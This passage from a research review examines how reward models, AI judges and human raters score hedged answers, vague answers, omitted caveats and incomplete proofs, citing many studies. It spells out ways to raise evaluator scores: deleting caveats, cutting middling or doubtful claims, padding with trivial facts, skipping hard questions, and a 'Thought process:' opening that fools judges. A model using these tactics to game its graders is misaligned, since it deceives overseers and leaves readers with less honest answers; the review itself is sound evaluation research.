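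After the correction, no model lost more than 1.8 points when the correct answer was hedged, and average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B now preferred the plain correct answer 65% of the time when it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly and 34% when it hadn't, which is much closer to the ideal. Since such a simple correction worked, the models' earlier scores probably depended on the hedging words much more than on whether the doubt was justified.

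The test used a single hedge on questions with short answers that anyone can check. A quiz answer hardly needs "I'm not entirely sure", and evaluators might penalize the same words less in a forecast or a diagnosis.

### Do evaluators dislike doubt or just extra words?

Earlier work had found a similar preference for stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on a benchmark that pairs a better answer with a worse one. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the answers and gave the models instructions explaining the scale. They picked the numbers at random, so the numbers carried no information about quality. When two copies of an answer differed only in that line, the models consistently favoured the copy with a high number (7 to 10) over the copy with a low one (0 to 3), whether the answer was the better or the worse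 of its pair. When the better answer had the low number and the worse one had the high number, the models chose the worse answer much more often.

Both copies in that experiment had an extra line, so added text alone can't explain the result. Fein and colleagues' hedge, however, made the answer longer and clumsier as well as less certain. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) helps separate these explanations because its benchmark, EMBER, also includes emphatic phrases such as "very confidently".

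EMBER tests AI judges in two ways. In one, the judge receives a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decides whether the model's answer is correct. In the other, it picks which of two responses to an instruction is correct. GPT-4o inserted the hedges and emphatic phrases, and people checked its edits. The first three columns of figures below cover 844 correct answers by GPT-4, and the last two cover 823 pairs of responses.

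| AI judge | Plain correct answers accepted | Emphatic correct answers accepted | Hedged correct answers accepted | Correct response picked, both plain | Correct response picked, only the correct one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
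| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's acceptance rate fell by about 5 points when answers included either emphasis or hedging, so on this task it may just have penalized extra words. GPT-4o's rate fell by 1.5 points with emphasis and 19 with hedging, which suggests that it penalized doubt. But the size of the effect varied, and hedging lowered GPT-4o's rate by only 6.6 points when the answers came from a different system. GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more of GPT-4's answers when they included a hedge, but it still penalized hedges when comparing two responses.

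GPT-4o also rejected more of GPT-4's wrong answers when they included a hedge (88.6%, compared with 82.1% without one). A judge like this would look more careful if tested only on wrong answers.

The penalty for hedging was large enough to reverse a comparison between two GPT models. Llama-3 70B, acting as judge, preferred the stronger model in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to that model's responses. The judges tested are all old by now, and the larger ones generally changed their verdicts less, so these figures may overstate the problem for current judges.

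Judges probably don't misread hedges in most cases. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked ten language models what probability a speaker had in mind when using words such as "probably". Seven gave numbers much like people's. But whether the statement was actually true affected the models' answers much more than people's. A judge affected in this way may confuse the author's doubt with its own view of the answer.

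### Do people mark down hedged answers?

The EMBER researchers also had nine people judge answers to 100 of the questions, with three people assigned to each version. The participants judged plain and emphatic answers correctly 87.3% of the time and hedged ones 87.0% of the time. Most answers in the benchmark were correct, so a dislike of hedges as strong as GPT-4o's would probably have noticeably lowered their accuracy on hedged answers, even with so few people.

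However, they had a reference answer to compare with, which raters choosing between two chatbot answers often lack. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined four sets of such choices that developers had used to train a reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%. In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. The raters therefore slightly disfavored hedged texts but did not particularly favor emphatic ones.

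Even that distaste may have been reasonable, because nobody assigned the hedges in these texts at random, and writers tend to hedge when they don't know the answer. Zhou and colleagues also put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine chatbots from 2023, and hedged answers were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for emphatic ones. A rater who couldn't check the answers would do well to treat hedged ones as more likely to be wrong. But if an evaluator already knows the right answer, a hedge provides no further evidence about whether the response is correct. This reasoning therefore doesn't justify the rejections by EMBER judges who had a reference answer and still rejected hedged correct answers.

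The reward model that developers trained on these choices penalized hedging heavily, though the choices showed only a mild distaste for it. Zhou and colleagues gave the model questions about capital cities, each with the opening words of a reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. These replies stopped before naming a city, so the exact scores may not mean much. But Fein and colleagues tested the same DeBERTa model and found that it also marked down hedges in complete answers.

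Confident writing can also stop raters from noticing errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions about tone. Paid raters, who could use Google or Wikipedia, then looked for factual errors. The researchers checked a subset of the texts more carefully themselves. The table leaves out responses that refused the task.

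| Instruction to the model | Texts in which raters found a factual error | Texts in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters reported the fewest errors in the texts where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 texts per instruction, so the true error rates are uncertain. They also knew what they were looking for. Still, the gap between raters and researchers was about 5 points for cautious texts and 22 for assertive ones, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance.

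In the same experiment, separate groups rated the texts for assertiveness and overall quality, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that assertiveness may raise quality ratings, or good answers may simply sound more assertive. The cautious texts got the worst quality ratings, but they also tended to be shorter, and 24% of the responses to the cautious instruction were refusals, compared with 3.5% without any instruction about tone. These differences make it hard to isolate the effect of hedging on quality ratings. The experiment is better evidence that raters judge wrong answers less harshly when the wording is assertive.

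### Readers take a plain answer as a confident one

Removing a hedge from an answer can make readers rely on it as much as if it claimed certainty. Zhou and colleagues had 25 people play a trivia game about obscure capital cities with an AI helper. The players saw only the start of the AI's reply, then chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer later. They relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when the reply began with a confident phrase such as "I'm certain it's", and just as often when it began with a plain one such as "The answer is". When it began with a hedge such as "I'm not sure", they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

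Dropping doubt matters when the answer is wrong. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. For some people, half of the engine's answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for others with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

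| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Wish to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |

First-person hedges made people more accurate but less keen to use the system, so a developer who went by user satisfaction would remove the version that served users best. People with no AI got 74.2% right, and the system was wrong half the time, so the hedges mostly undid the harm of trusting it. A more accurate system would do less harm, and hedging its answers at random would put people off correct ones.

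The impersonal hedges didn't make people want to use the system less, and in the comparison between groups, their effects on agreement and accuracy were too small to be reliable. Perhaps "I'm not sure" makes the speaker seem less competent, while "it's not clear" suggests that the topic itself is uncertain. If so, evaluators might also penalize caveats less, because caveats usually describe limits of the evidence rather than the author's ability.

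*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports another experiment, in which people agreed with an AI system more when it marked its uncertainty on individual words or word fragments. When it expressed uncertainty about the whole answer, people became less confident in their own final answers. Marking specific words may make an answer look more trustworthy, but it didn't help people find errors. It also doesn't show the reader what might be wrong, as a caveat would.

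### Vague answers

An author can avoid both hedges and mistakes by being vague. A reader could check the claim that "exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers the risk of diabetes." "Exercise supports health and improves well-being" sounds just as confident, but it is almost impossible to get wrong because it leaves out the details that would have needed hedging.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how people and models respond to vague answers. For 100 questions, mostly about research on language processing, a language model rewrote answers to make them vaguer. It then rewrote the vague versions to make them specific again, so that both answers in each pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority choice with those of four reward models and three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7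 Sonnet).

Both kinds of model chose the vague answer more often than people did. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. Across the five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied, which included vagueness, length and jargon, models and people disagreed 39.4% of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove false, and that models learn to do the same from the raters' choices. This is plausible, but the vague answers in their study also tended to mention more topics, which a model may have scored as thoroughness. Whatever the cause, an evaluator that penalises hedges and rewards vagueness encourages authors to handle doubt by being vague, which is the least useful way. "Supports health" gives a reader no specific claim to look up,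 unlike "I'm not sure that it lowers the risk of diabetes".

### Admitting a weakness to persuade

Research on persuasion is more relevant to caveats because it tests whether a specific admission helps or hurts. A one-sided message gives only the case for something, while a two-sided message also mentions points against it. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reanalysed 107 comparisons of the two, with about 20,000 participants, from O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis.

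O'Keefe and Hoeken expressed the difference in persuasiveness as a correlation, r, which is positive when the two-sided message persuades more. The average was −0.002, practically zero, but individual comparisons varied a great deal. Their prediction interval, the range in which the result of a similar new comparison would probably fall, ran from −0.277 to 0.273. The typical average effect for the 30 kinds of message choice they reviewed was only about 0.10, so admitting a weakness could plausibly help or hurt by more than most of those choices do on average.

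Some of this variation depends on whether the author answers the opposing point. Outside advertising, two-sided messages that answer the objection tend to be more credible and more persuasive than one-sided messages. Those that mention the objection without answering it tend to be less persuasive and no more credible. In advertising, a seller who admits a weakness without answering it tends to gain credibility but be no more or less persuasive, perhaps because buyers don't expect such honesty from a seller.

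For the reading programme, an author could report that the third trial found no gain and answer that objection by adding that its schools had skipped half the sessions. This would probably make the case stronger. "Every trial lasted only a term" is harder to answer, because nobody has run a longer trial. Many honest caveats are similarly hard to answer, and outside advertising, caveats of this type tend to make a message less persuasive. These are only tendencies. O'Keefe and Hoeken also calculated 93 prediction intervals for narrower conditions, such as a particular type of message or audience, and 90 of them included both gains and losses in persuasion.

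Persuasiveness is also different from quality. A head teacher who reads that the trials lasted one term should be a little less eager to buy the programme, but a grader should still give the report credit for saying so. The persuasion results apply to scoring only if graders judge quality by how convinced they are. Hosking and colleagues' raters may have done something like this when they let errors in assertive texts pass.

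### What happens when the caveat goes?

The hedge results don't establish whether evaluators reward an author for deleting a specific limitation, risk warning or contrary finding. They might, partly because caveats often contain hedging words. If a reward model penalizes "may" and "unclear" wherever they occur, "the gain may not last" will lose points along with "I'm not sure". The author could then avoid much of the penalty, without hiding anything, by stating the limitation as a plain fact, such as "no trial lasted longer than a term".

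On the other hand, a caveat can show that the author knows the subject. A reviewer who knows that reading gains often fade will probably think better of a report that says so. Another evaluator may not think of the point and, because of omission neglect, may not penalize a report that leaves it out. Fox and colleagues' AI judges, for example, usually failed to mark a clinical note down for one missing fact. So deleting a caveat may often not lower a score, but that doesn't mean it raises the score.

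To separate these possibilities, a researcher could have evaluators score four versions of the same report: the original, one without the caveat, one without an unimportant sentence of the same length, and one with a general hedge in place of the caveat. If evaluators reward the missing caveat itself, removing it should raise the score more than removing the unimportant sentence. If they dislike doubt in general, the version with the hedge should also score poorly. Experts would also need to confirm that the caveat was true and important, since a good evaluator should reward cutting a pointless disclaimer.

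Peer review would be a good place to run this test, with human or AI reviewers. If authors admit in a paper that their sample was small, reviewers can repeat that admission as a criticism. If the authors delete the sentence, the sample is just as small, but reviewers have to notice the problem themselves.

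## Do graders penalise missing reasoning steps?

Readers can sometimes supply a missing reasoning step themselves, whereas a head teacher who isn't told about the third reading trial can't work out that it happened. The shortened reading summary left out the conversion from points to months. Readers who know how much pupils normally gain in a month can redo it, but others have to take the result on trust.

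A grader who notices a gap in an argument has to decide whether it is routine or fatal. A gap is routine if the reader can fill it with a little effort, and fatal if the conclusion doesn't follow or the writer has left out the hardest part of the work. Mathematical proofs are useful for studying this decision because experts can usually agree on whether a proof holds, and competitions have established scales for partial marks.

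### Which gaps experts excuse

In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges marked more than 5,000 proofs by language models as correct or incorrect. All had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of their country's selection for it. Their instructions included rules about gaps and required them to accept any proof that would earn at least 5 points out of 7 in a competition.

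| Gap in the proof | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A step that follows without much reasoning or manual work | costs about 1 point |
| An edge case that is easy to settle | costs about 1 point |
| A step called trivial when it isn't immediately obvious why | proof rejected |
| Heavy algebra, even if the proof outlines the method | proof rejected |
| A general claim based on a pattern that the proof doesn't establish | proof rejected |

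A proof could have two gaps that were easy to fill and still pass. Under the rules, whether a gap was acceptable depended mostly on how much work it left for the reader. The judges had to reject proofs that outlined a method and left the reader to carry out pages of algebra, even if a competent reader could do it.

When a model called a step trivial, the rules also required the judges to assume the worst, that the model didn't know how to derive it. Mathematicians writing for colleagues often skip such steps, so the rule would be unfair to them. But the models were instructed to explain every step, skip no computations and say so if they couldn't prove something. A model that could derive the step therefore had good reason to write it out, and leaving it out was stronger evidence of a problem. The models said that they couldn't solve the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions,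 and 109 of those admissions came from OpenAI's o3.

Two judges independently marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so the rules seem to have been reasonably clear. Partway through the project, the researchers also gave the judges a list of possible problems written by another model, o4-mini. It had to flag every step that a proof called trivial, even if the step was trivial. The judges said the lists made them faster and better at finding errors.

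*QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) used a finer scale. In that study, 48 experts scored more than 1,300 university-level proofs by five language models from 0 to 1, with 0.9 as the pass mark. A proof that was sound except for one unexplained fact was supposed to get 0.9 and pass, while a proof with one small, isolated error was supposed to get 0.75 and fail.

The experts didn't always keep to this distinction. One algebra problem relied on the fact that an isomorphism, a structure-preserving match between two number systems, leaves every fraction unchanged. The proof takes only a few lines. The match sends 1 to 1, so it sends 1 + 1 to 1 + 1, and so on up to every fraction. A solution by Gemini 3.0 Pro used this fact without proving it and was too brief at another step. The expert asked only for small improvements but gave the solution 0.75, which is a fail. Dekoninck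 and colleagues' judges would probably have accepted it. Even among experts, whether a gap counts as routine depends partly on what the grader expects the author to spell out.

### One skipped number

An omission can invalidate a solution even when every written step is true. *R-PRM* (2025), a paper about models that score solutions step by step, includes a solution that checks candidate numbers in order but skips 19. Two step-scoring models gave the next step 0.99 and 0.86 out of 1. A model that worked through the solution again before scoring gave the same step 0.05.

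An invented task shows why this kind of gap is hard to judge. Suppose a student has to find the smallest prime number above 13 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 8. The student finds that 17 leaves 1, 23 leaves 7 and 29 leaves 5, and carries on to 43, which leaves 3. These remainders are all correct, but the student skipped 19, which also leaves 3 and is the right answer. If the task had asked for a remainder of 7, skipping 19 would have been harmless, because the answer would still be 23.

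A grader who only checks whether each written step is true will accept both solutions. To tell them apart, the grader has to notice that 19 is missing and then test it, which means doing part of the student's work. A model that reconstructs the solution might do this. But we can't tell from one example how often step-scoring models miss such gaps. A score of 0.05 would also be too harsh for a solution in which 19 turned out not to matter.

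### How AI graders score incomplete proofs

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) compared AI graders with experts on 435 proofs that language models had written for 145 competition problems. Both scored the proofs from 0 to 7. The experts had a marking scheme for each problem that divided the points among the steps of a solution. For one problem about polynomials, proving the last lemma was worth 2 points, and a proof that stopped after the second of four steps could earn at most 3.

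The researchers tested each AI grader with and without a reference solution and the marking scheme. The table shows how far each grader's average score was above or below the experts'.

| AI grader | Problem and proof only | With reference solution and marking scheme |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +0.73 |
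| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.82 |

All of the graders were too generous when given only the problem and the proof. Giving them extra material almost eliminated o3's bias, but GPT-4o still gave nearly 2 points too many.

Without the reference solution and marking scheme, o3 gave weak proofs, worth 0 to 2 points, about 1.7 points too many, but it gave strong proofs, worth 5 to 7, about 0.8 points less than it did with that material. Its scores were bunched towards the middle rather than uniformly too high, as one would expect from a grader who can't tell how much of the argument is there. Ma and colleagues similarly explain that a grader without this material struggles to judge how far a proof has progressed.

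They also found that o3 gave about 1.4 points too many on problems it couldn't solve itself. This makes sense if a grader can't tell whether a missing step was easy unless it can supply the step itself. But the proofs o3 graded included its own failed attempts at those problems, so the effect may partly be the same generosity towards weak proofs.

The results were similar for university-level proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues' experts passed 67.7% of them, compared with 74.1% for GPT-5.2 Pro and 90.2% for Llama 4 Maverick. Even GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest of the seven AI judges overall, passed 38% of the proofs that the experts had failed, while Llama 4 Maverick passed about three-quarters of them.

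These proofs contained the models' own faults. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and added faults, such as applying a lemma without justification, so that each solution should lose particular points. Two experts then graded the resulting 48 solutions.

The experts' agreement was 0.76 on quadratic weighted kappa, which gives large differences more weight than small ones. No AI grader reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and marking scheme, and the best scored only 0.53 without them.

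Ospanov and colleagues give detailed results for four models that had this extra material. Each model graded every solution 16 times, and its most common score was used. On average, Kimi-K2.5 scored solutions 2.2 points too high, Qwen3.5-27B 1.8 points too high and Gemini 3 Pro 1.4 points too high, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored them 0.6 points too low. In Ma and colleagues' test, o3 showed no bias. The models could explain the difference, but the proofs were also different. A damaged copy of a correct solution probably looks more complete than a model's failed attempt at a hard problem.

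The averages cover every kind of injected fault, so they don't show how much of the excess came from missing steps. They also come from only six problems. But they do show that AI graders can give faulty proofs too many points even when they have a marking scheme.

### Fatal gaps that look minor

Ma and colleagues examined 50 solutions on which their best grader, which combined several runs of o3, had often disagreed with the experts. One recurring mistake was that the grader treated a fatal error as a minor omission. For example, a proof by DeepSeek-R1 depended on the claim that a certain expression is never negative. The expression can be negative, so the proof fails, but the grader treated the problem as a missing justification and gave partial credit.

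Strictly, that is a false claim rather than a gap. But a grader cannot tell whether an unproved claim is true without trying to prove or refute it, so a grader who is lenient about missing justifications will also be lenient about some errors. On Gonzalez and colleagues' scale, mistaking a small error for an unexplained fact raises the score from 0.75 to 0.9 and turns a fail into a pass.

A missing condition can be just as serious. Gonzalez and colleagues describe a problem about plane graphs, which are networks of points and lines drawn without crossings. The dual of a plane graph has a point in each region of the original drawing, including the outside, and a line crossing each original line. The dual has as many regions as the original has points, but only if the original is all in one piece. For example, two separate triangles have six points in total, but their dual has only five regions.

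All five models wrote solutions that ignored this condition, and the expert gave each of them 0.5. An AI judge gave one of the solutions 0.9 and called its construction mathematically sound. A few words saying that the graph is connected could have fixed the omission, so the length of the missing text is a poor guide to how serious a gap is.

But admitting a restriction didn't necessarily help. In another problem, the graph could be infinite. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro openly assumed that it was finite, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 mentioned a tool for infinite sets and then used an argument that works only for finite ones. The experts gave all three solutions 0.25 because they were grading how much of the problem each proof had solved, and all three covered only finite graphs.

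### Routine steps that cost too much

AI graders can also be too harsh. Ma and colleagues' best grader scored 12.2% of proofs more than 1 point too low and 10.8% more than 1 point too high. One cause of the low scores was that it required too much justification. When a solution left out a trivial step or contained a small slip, the grader sometimes treated everything that followed as unproved. In one geometry solution, it rejected a long series of claims about angles and lines because of a single mislabelled point, although the overall approach was valid.

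Gonzalez and colleagues found that whether AI judges scored proofs too high or too low varied by subject. In combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct something new, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.36 above the experts and Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30 above. In complex analysis, where many proofs follow a standard recipe, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.14 below the experts and Grok 4 0.15 below. The researchers suggest that experts accept implicit steps in a familiar calculation, while AI judges require them to be stated.

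If that is right, the judges were strict about missing steps that were easy to supply but lenient about ones that might have been central to the proof. There is little evidence for this, though. Only six of the 214 problems that the researchers could classify when checking for online solutions were in complex analysis, so the result for that field probably comes from few proofs. The researchers also didn't measure how removing a step changed the score. And the experts who failed Gemini's algebra solution were fairly strict about routine steps too.

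Gonzalez and colleagues also gave their judges a stricter rubric that demanded step-by-step derivations and penalised using advanced theorems without proof. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under the ordinary rubric and 0.67 under the strict one. The researchers take this as a sign that judges barely respond to rubrics. But the experts had graded only under the ordinary rubric, so a judge that followed the strict one faithfully should have agreed with them less.

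The change in scores is better evidence, and it was small. The average score for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs, for example, fell from 0.957 to 0.926. DeepSeek-V3's grading changed more, and it rejected 16.1% of expert-approved proofs, up from 12.3%. Some of the extra rejections may have been correct under the new rules.

### When there is no reasoning at all

Sometimes a model timed out and returned only the problem statement followed by an error message. Gonzalez and colleagues' experts gave these outputs 0, but GPT-5.2 Pro repeatedly gave them 0.25 or 0.5. An output with no proof could therefore get as high a score from GPT-5.2 Pro as the flawed constructions of the dual graph got from the experts. GPT-5.2 Pro also gave 0.25 to proofs of unrelated theorems, which the experts scored 0.

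GPT-5.2 Pro explained one of the 0.5 scores as credit for "including the correct problem context and formatting". This is weak evidence of why it gave the score, because the researchers had each judge give a number first and its reasons afterwards. The same applies to a case in which GPT-5.2 Pro gave an analysis proof 0.5 and then described a fatal flaw in it. It may have detected the flaw before scoring and given 0.5 anyway, or detected it only while explaining the score. Asking for the reasons first might have led to a lower score.

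A response can also look reasoned without containing any reasoning. Gonzalez and colleagues cite *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which found that an opening such as "Thought process:" could lead judges to accept answers they should have rejected. A judge fooled this way can't be checking whether any reasoning follows the opening.

Many evaluations ignore the reasoning and check only the final answer, so a broken argument gets full credit if its answer is right. Dekoninck and colleagues measured how often this happens by having people check the proofs behind correct answers to 112 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar scores when only the answer counted, but requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

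### Missing steps or polished writing?

The generous scores could mean that AI graders overrate proofs that look complete. Ma and colleagues examined the 20 proofs for which o3's scores with and without a reference solution and marking scheme differed most, by at least 4 points. In 80% of them, sophisticated presentation hid a basic logical error. Without the reference material, o3 gave one of its own proofs full marks and called it "essentially correct". When given the material, it found that a central inequality fails in some cases and gave the proof 1 point.

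A proof's visual appearance seems to matter less. Scores from Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick rose slightly with the density of mathematical typesetting, but the correlations were only 0.17 and 0.16, which account for under 3% of the variation in each model's scores. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores showed no such tendency.

A grader may accept a polished but flawed proof simply because it can't find the fault, and it might also accept a clumsy proof with the same gap. Most of the bad proofs that fool a grader will be polished anyway, because language models write fluent, well-organised proofs whether or not they have solved the problem. To find out whether polish itself affects the score, a researcher would have to put the same gap into a polished proof and a clumsy one and compare the results.

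Dekoninck and colleagues found that strong AI judges can do well when the decision is simpler. They gave the AI judges the human judges' rules about acceptable gaps and asked only whether each of 292 proofs was correct. GPT-5 matched the human verdict 89.3% of the time, close to the 90.4% agreement between two people. GPT-4.1 matched it 61.4% of the time, which is worse than rejecting every proof, since 64% of them were incorrect. A reference solution didn't help the judges much, and GPT-5's accuracy was practically unchanged with one.

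The reference solution may have made so little difference to pass-or-fail verdicts because they don't require the judge to decide how much of a proof is missing. To give partial marks, o3 needed information on which steps counted and how much each was worth. Its average bias disappeared when it had the marking scheme, even though the proofs were just as polished, so a general preference for polish is less likely to be the main explanation. AI graders do penalise missing steps that they recognise as important, but they tend to give a proof credit for looking finished when they can't tell whether a step matters.

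## Which omissions raise a score, and when does silence backfire?

An author who knew how an evaluator combined information could work out which parts of a report to cut to raise its score. Suppose a report has four items that would each earn 9 out of 10 and a fifth that would earn 6, and the evaluator uses the averaging rule with an initial impression of 5 and equal weights. The four strong items alone give a rating of (5 + 36) ÷ 5 = 8.2. Adding the fifth lowers the rating to (5 + 42) ÷ 6 ≈ 7.83. The author scores higher by cutting the fifth item, even though it is better than neutral and may well be useful to the reader.

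An evaluator who adds up item scores would give a higher rating if the author kept the same item. If an evaluator notices the gap and guesses the missing score, the omission can raise or lower the rating. A guess of 7 gives a rating of 8.0, which is still higher than with the item included, but a guess of 4 gives 7.5, which is lower.

| How the evaluator rates | Cutting an item pays if its value is below | Change in rating from cutting item i |
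|---|---|---|
| Adding, gap ignored | the neutral point | −wᵢsᵢ |
| Averaging, gap ignored | the current rating | wᵢ(R − sᵢ) ÷ (W − wᵢ) |
| Averaging, with an inferred value | the value the evaluator would assume | wᵢ(ŝᵢ − sᵢ) ÷ W |

R is the rating with every item included, and W is the total weight, including that of the initial impression. As before, wᵢ and sᵢ are an item's weight and value, and ŝᵢ is the value the evaluator would infer.

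When evaluators average the quality of a report's items, a middling item lowers the score of a strong report but raises the score of a weak one, as with the reports on methods and data. An author can therefore gain more by cutting a middling item when the rest of the report is better.

One cut can also make another worthwhile, because it raises the rating, which may then exceed the value of another item. A report with items worth 9, 8, 7 and 6 gets 7.0 in full, 7.25 without the 6, and 7.33 without the 6 and 7. Cutting the 8 as well would lower the rating to 7.0, because the initial impression of 5 would make up half the average. Without an initial impression, each cut would raise the rating until only the 9 was left.

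### Authors who include too much

People seem bad at using omissions to raise a score. In *The Presenter's Paradox*, Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2012) asked some participants to choose what to put in a package and others to judge it. Each judge saw only one version.

| Package, and what people judged | Without the extra | With the extra | Presenters who included the extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPod and cover; extra: one free song (price they would pay) | $242 | $177 | 11 of 12 |
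| Hotel with a five-star pool; extra: a three-star restaurant (price per night) | $109 | $92 | 54 of 75 |
| $750 fine for littering; extra: two hours of community service (severity, 1 to 7) | 5.8 | 5.2 | 25 of 29 |
| $1,750 scholarship; extra: $15 for textbooks (generosity, 1 to 7) | 4.3 | 3.3 | 32 of 50 |

In all four cases, most presenters included the extra, which made the package look worse. The people playing hotel owners expected the restaurant to raise the price from $93 to $99. The presenters who chose the littering penalty were government employees.

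These results fit averaging, but the judges may also have drawn conclusions from the added item. A three-star restaurant might suggest that the rest of the hotel is mediocre too. Weaver and colleagues argue that such inferences can't fully explain the results, because the free song had a similar effect whether or not people knew iPods well. That check used fewer than 30 people, so it could easily have missed a difference. The littering penalty is better evidence, since the sign states the whole punishment and leaves little to infer. Still, someone might take two hours of community service as a hint that the state doesn't care much about litter.

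A later study in the series varied how people read the scholarship offer. Recipients told to form a general impression rated their happiness at 6.0 out of 7 without the textbook money and 4.9 with it. Those told to memorise the individual components gave ratings of 6.4 without it and 6.7 with it, and the difference was no longer reliable. A grader who marks a report item by item may therefore be less likely to lower the score because of a mildly good item than one who reads it through and gives a single overall score.

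The effect also depends on whether the evaluator can compare packages. In four studies, Weaver and Garcia (*The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*) found that people average the items in a package when they judge it alone, and add them up when they judge two packages side by side. Krüger and colleagues (*The Presenter's Paradox Revisited*, 2014) found that people preferred a bundle with an add-on more strongly when they could compare it directly with the same bundle without the add-on. They suggest that the comparison draws attention to the add-on.

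If this carries over to written answers, cutting the item worth 6 would help an answer if a rater marks it out of ten but hurt it if a rater compares it with the full version. A developer who collected both kinds of rating could reach opposite conclusions about whether to keep the same paragraph.

### Scoring only what an answer states

Some automatic measures of accuracy are averages by design. *FActScore* (2023) introduced an influential one. It splits an answer into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information, and calculates

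score = facts in the answer that the source supports ÷ all facts in the answer

This measures precision, the share of an answer's claims that are right. A supported fact counts as 1 and an unsupported one as 0. *OpenFActScore* (2025) notes that the method assumes every fact is equally important. The method is therefore the averaging rule with equal weights and no initial impression, and a fact that the answer omits has no effect on the score.

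Suppose a model could make ten claims, nine with a 0.9 chance of being right and one with a 0.5 chance. If it makes all ten, its expected score is (9 × 0.9 + 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.86. If it drops the doubtful one, the score rises to 0.9. But the reader may need the doubtful claim most, since predicting whether a reading gain will last is harder than stating the pupils' ages. Because the average includes no initial impression, the highest-scoring answer is the single claim the model is surest of.

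A model can also raise its score by padding. If it keeps all ten claims and adds five obvious ones, each with a 0.99 chance of being right, its expected score is about 0.90.

*FActScore* acknowledges that a model could score higher by stating fewer facts or by declining to answer too often. It leaves recall, or how much of the relevant information an answer covers, for later work. A model's overall score is an average over only the questions it answers, so skipping a hard question doesn't lower the score.

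These choices still make a large difference. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared methods for making models more accurate, using biographies and the Alpaca-Fact prompts. With every method but one, 178 to 223 of the 490 biographies contained filler claims. When claims were filtered for relevance, the precision of methods that produce long answers fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact.

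The exception was a method called FAITH, which had the opposite problem. Its precision on Alpaca-Fact was 0.101 when answers with no claims counted as zero, but 0.781 when they were left out. If both figures are averages over answers, about seven in eight of its answers contained no claims.

The same study shows that a model can also raise its score by dropping true claims. On claims where two human annotators agreed, the automatic checker was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A true but obscure fact can therefore be worth cutting if the checker is likely to reject it. When the researchers checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods with long answers, so a model scored that way would do best to stick to what the article says.

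### What recall changes

Wei and colleagues replied to this problem in 2024 by adding a recall term. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, give the formula as

recall = min(S ÷ K, 1)

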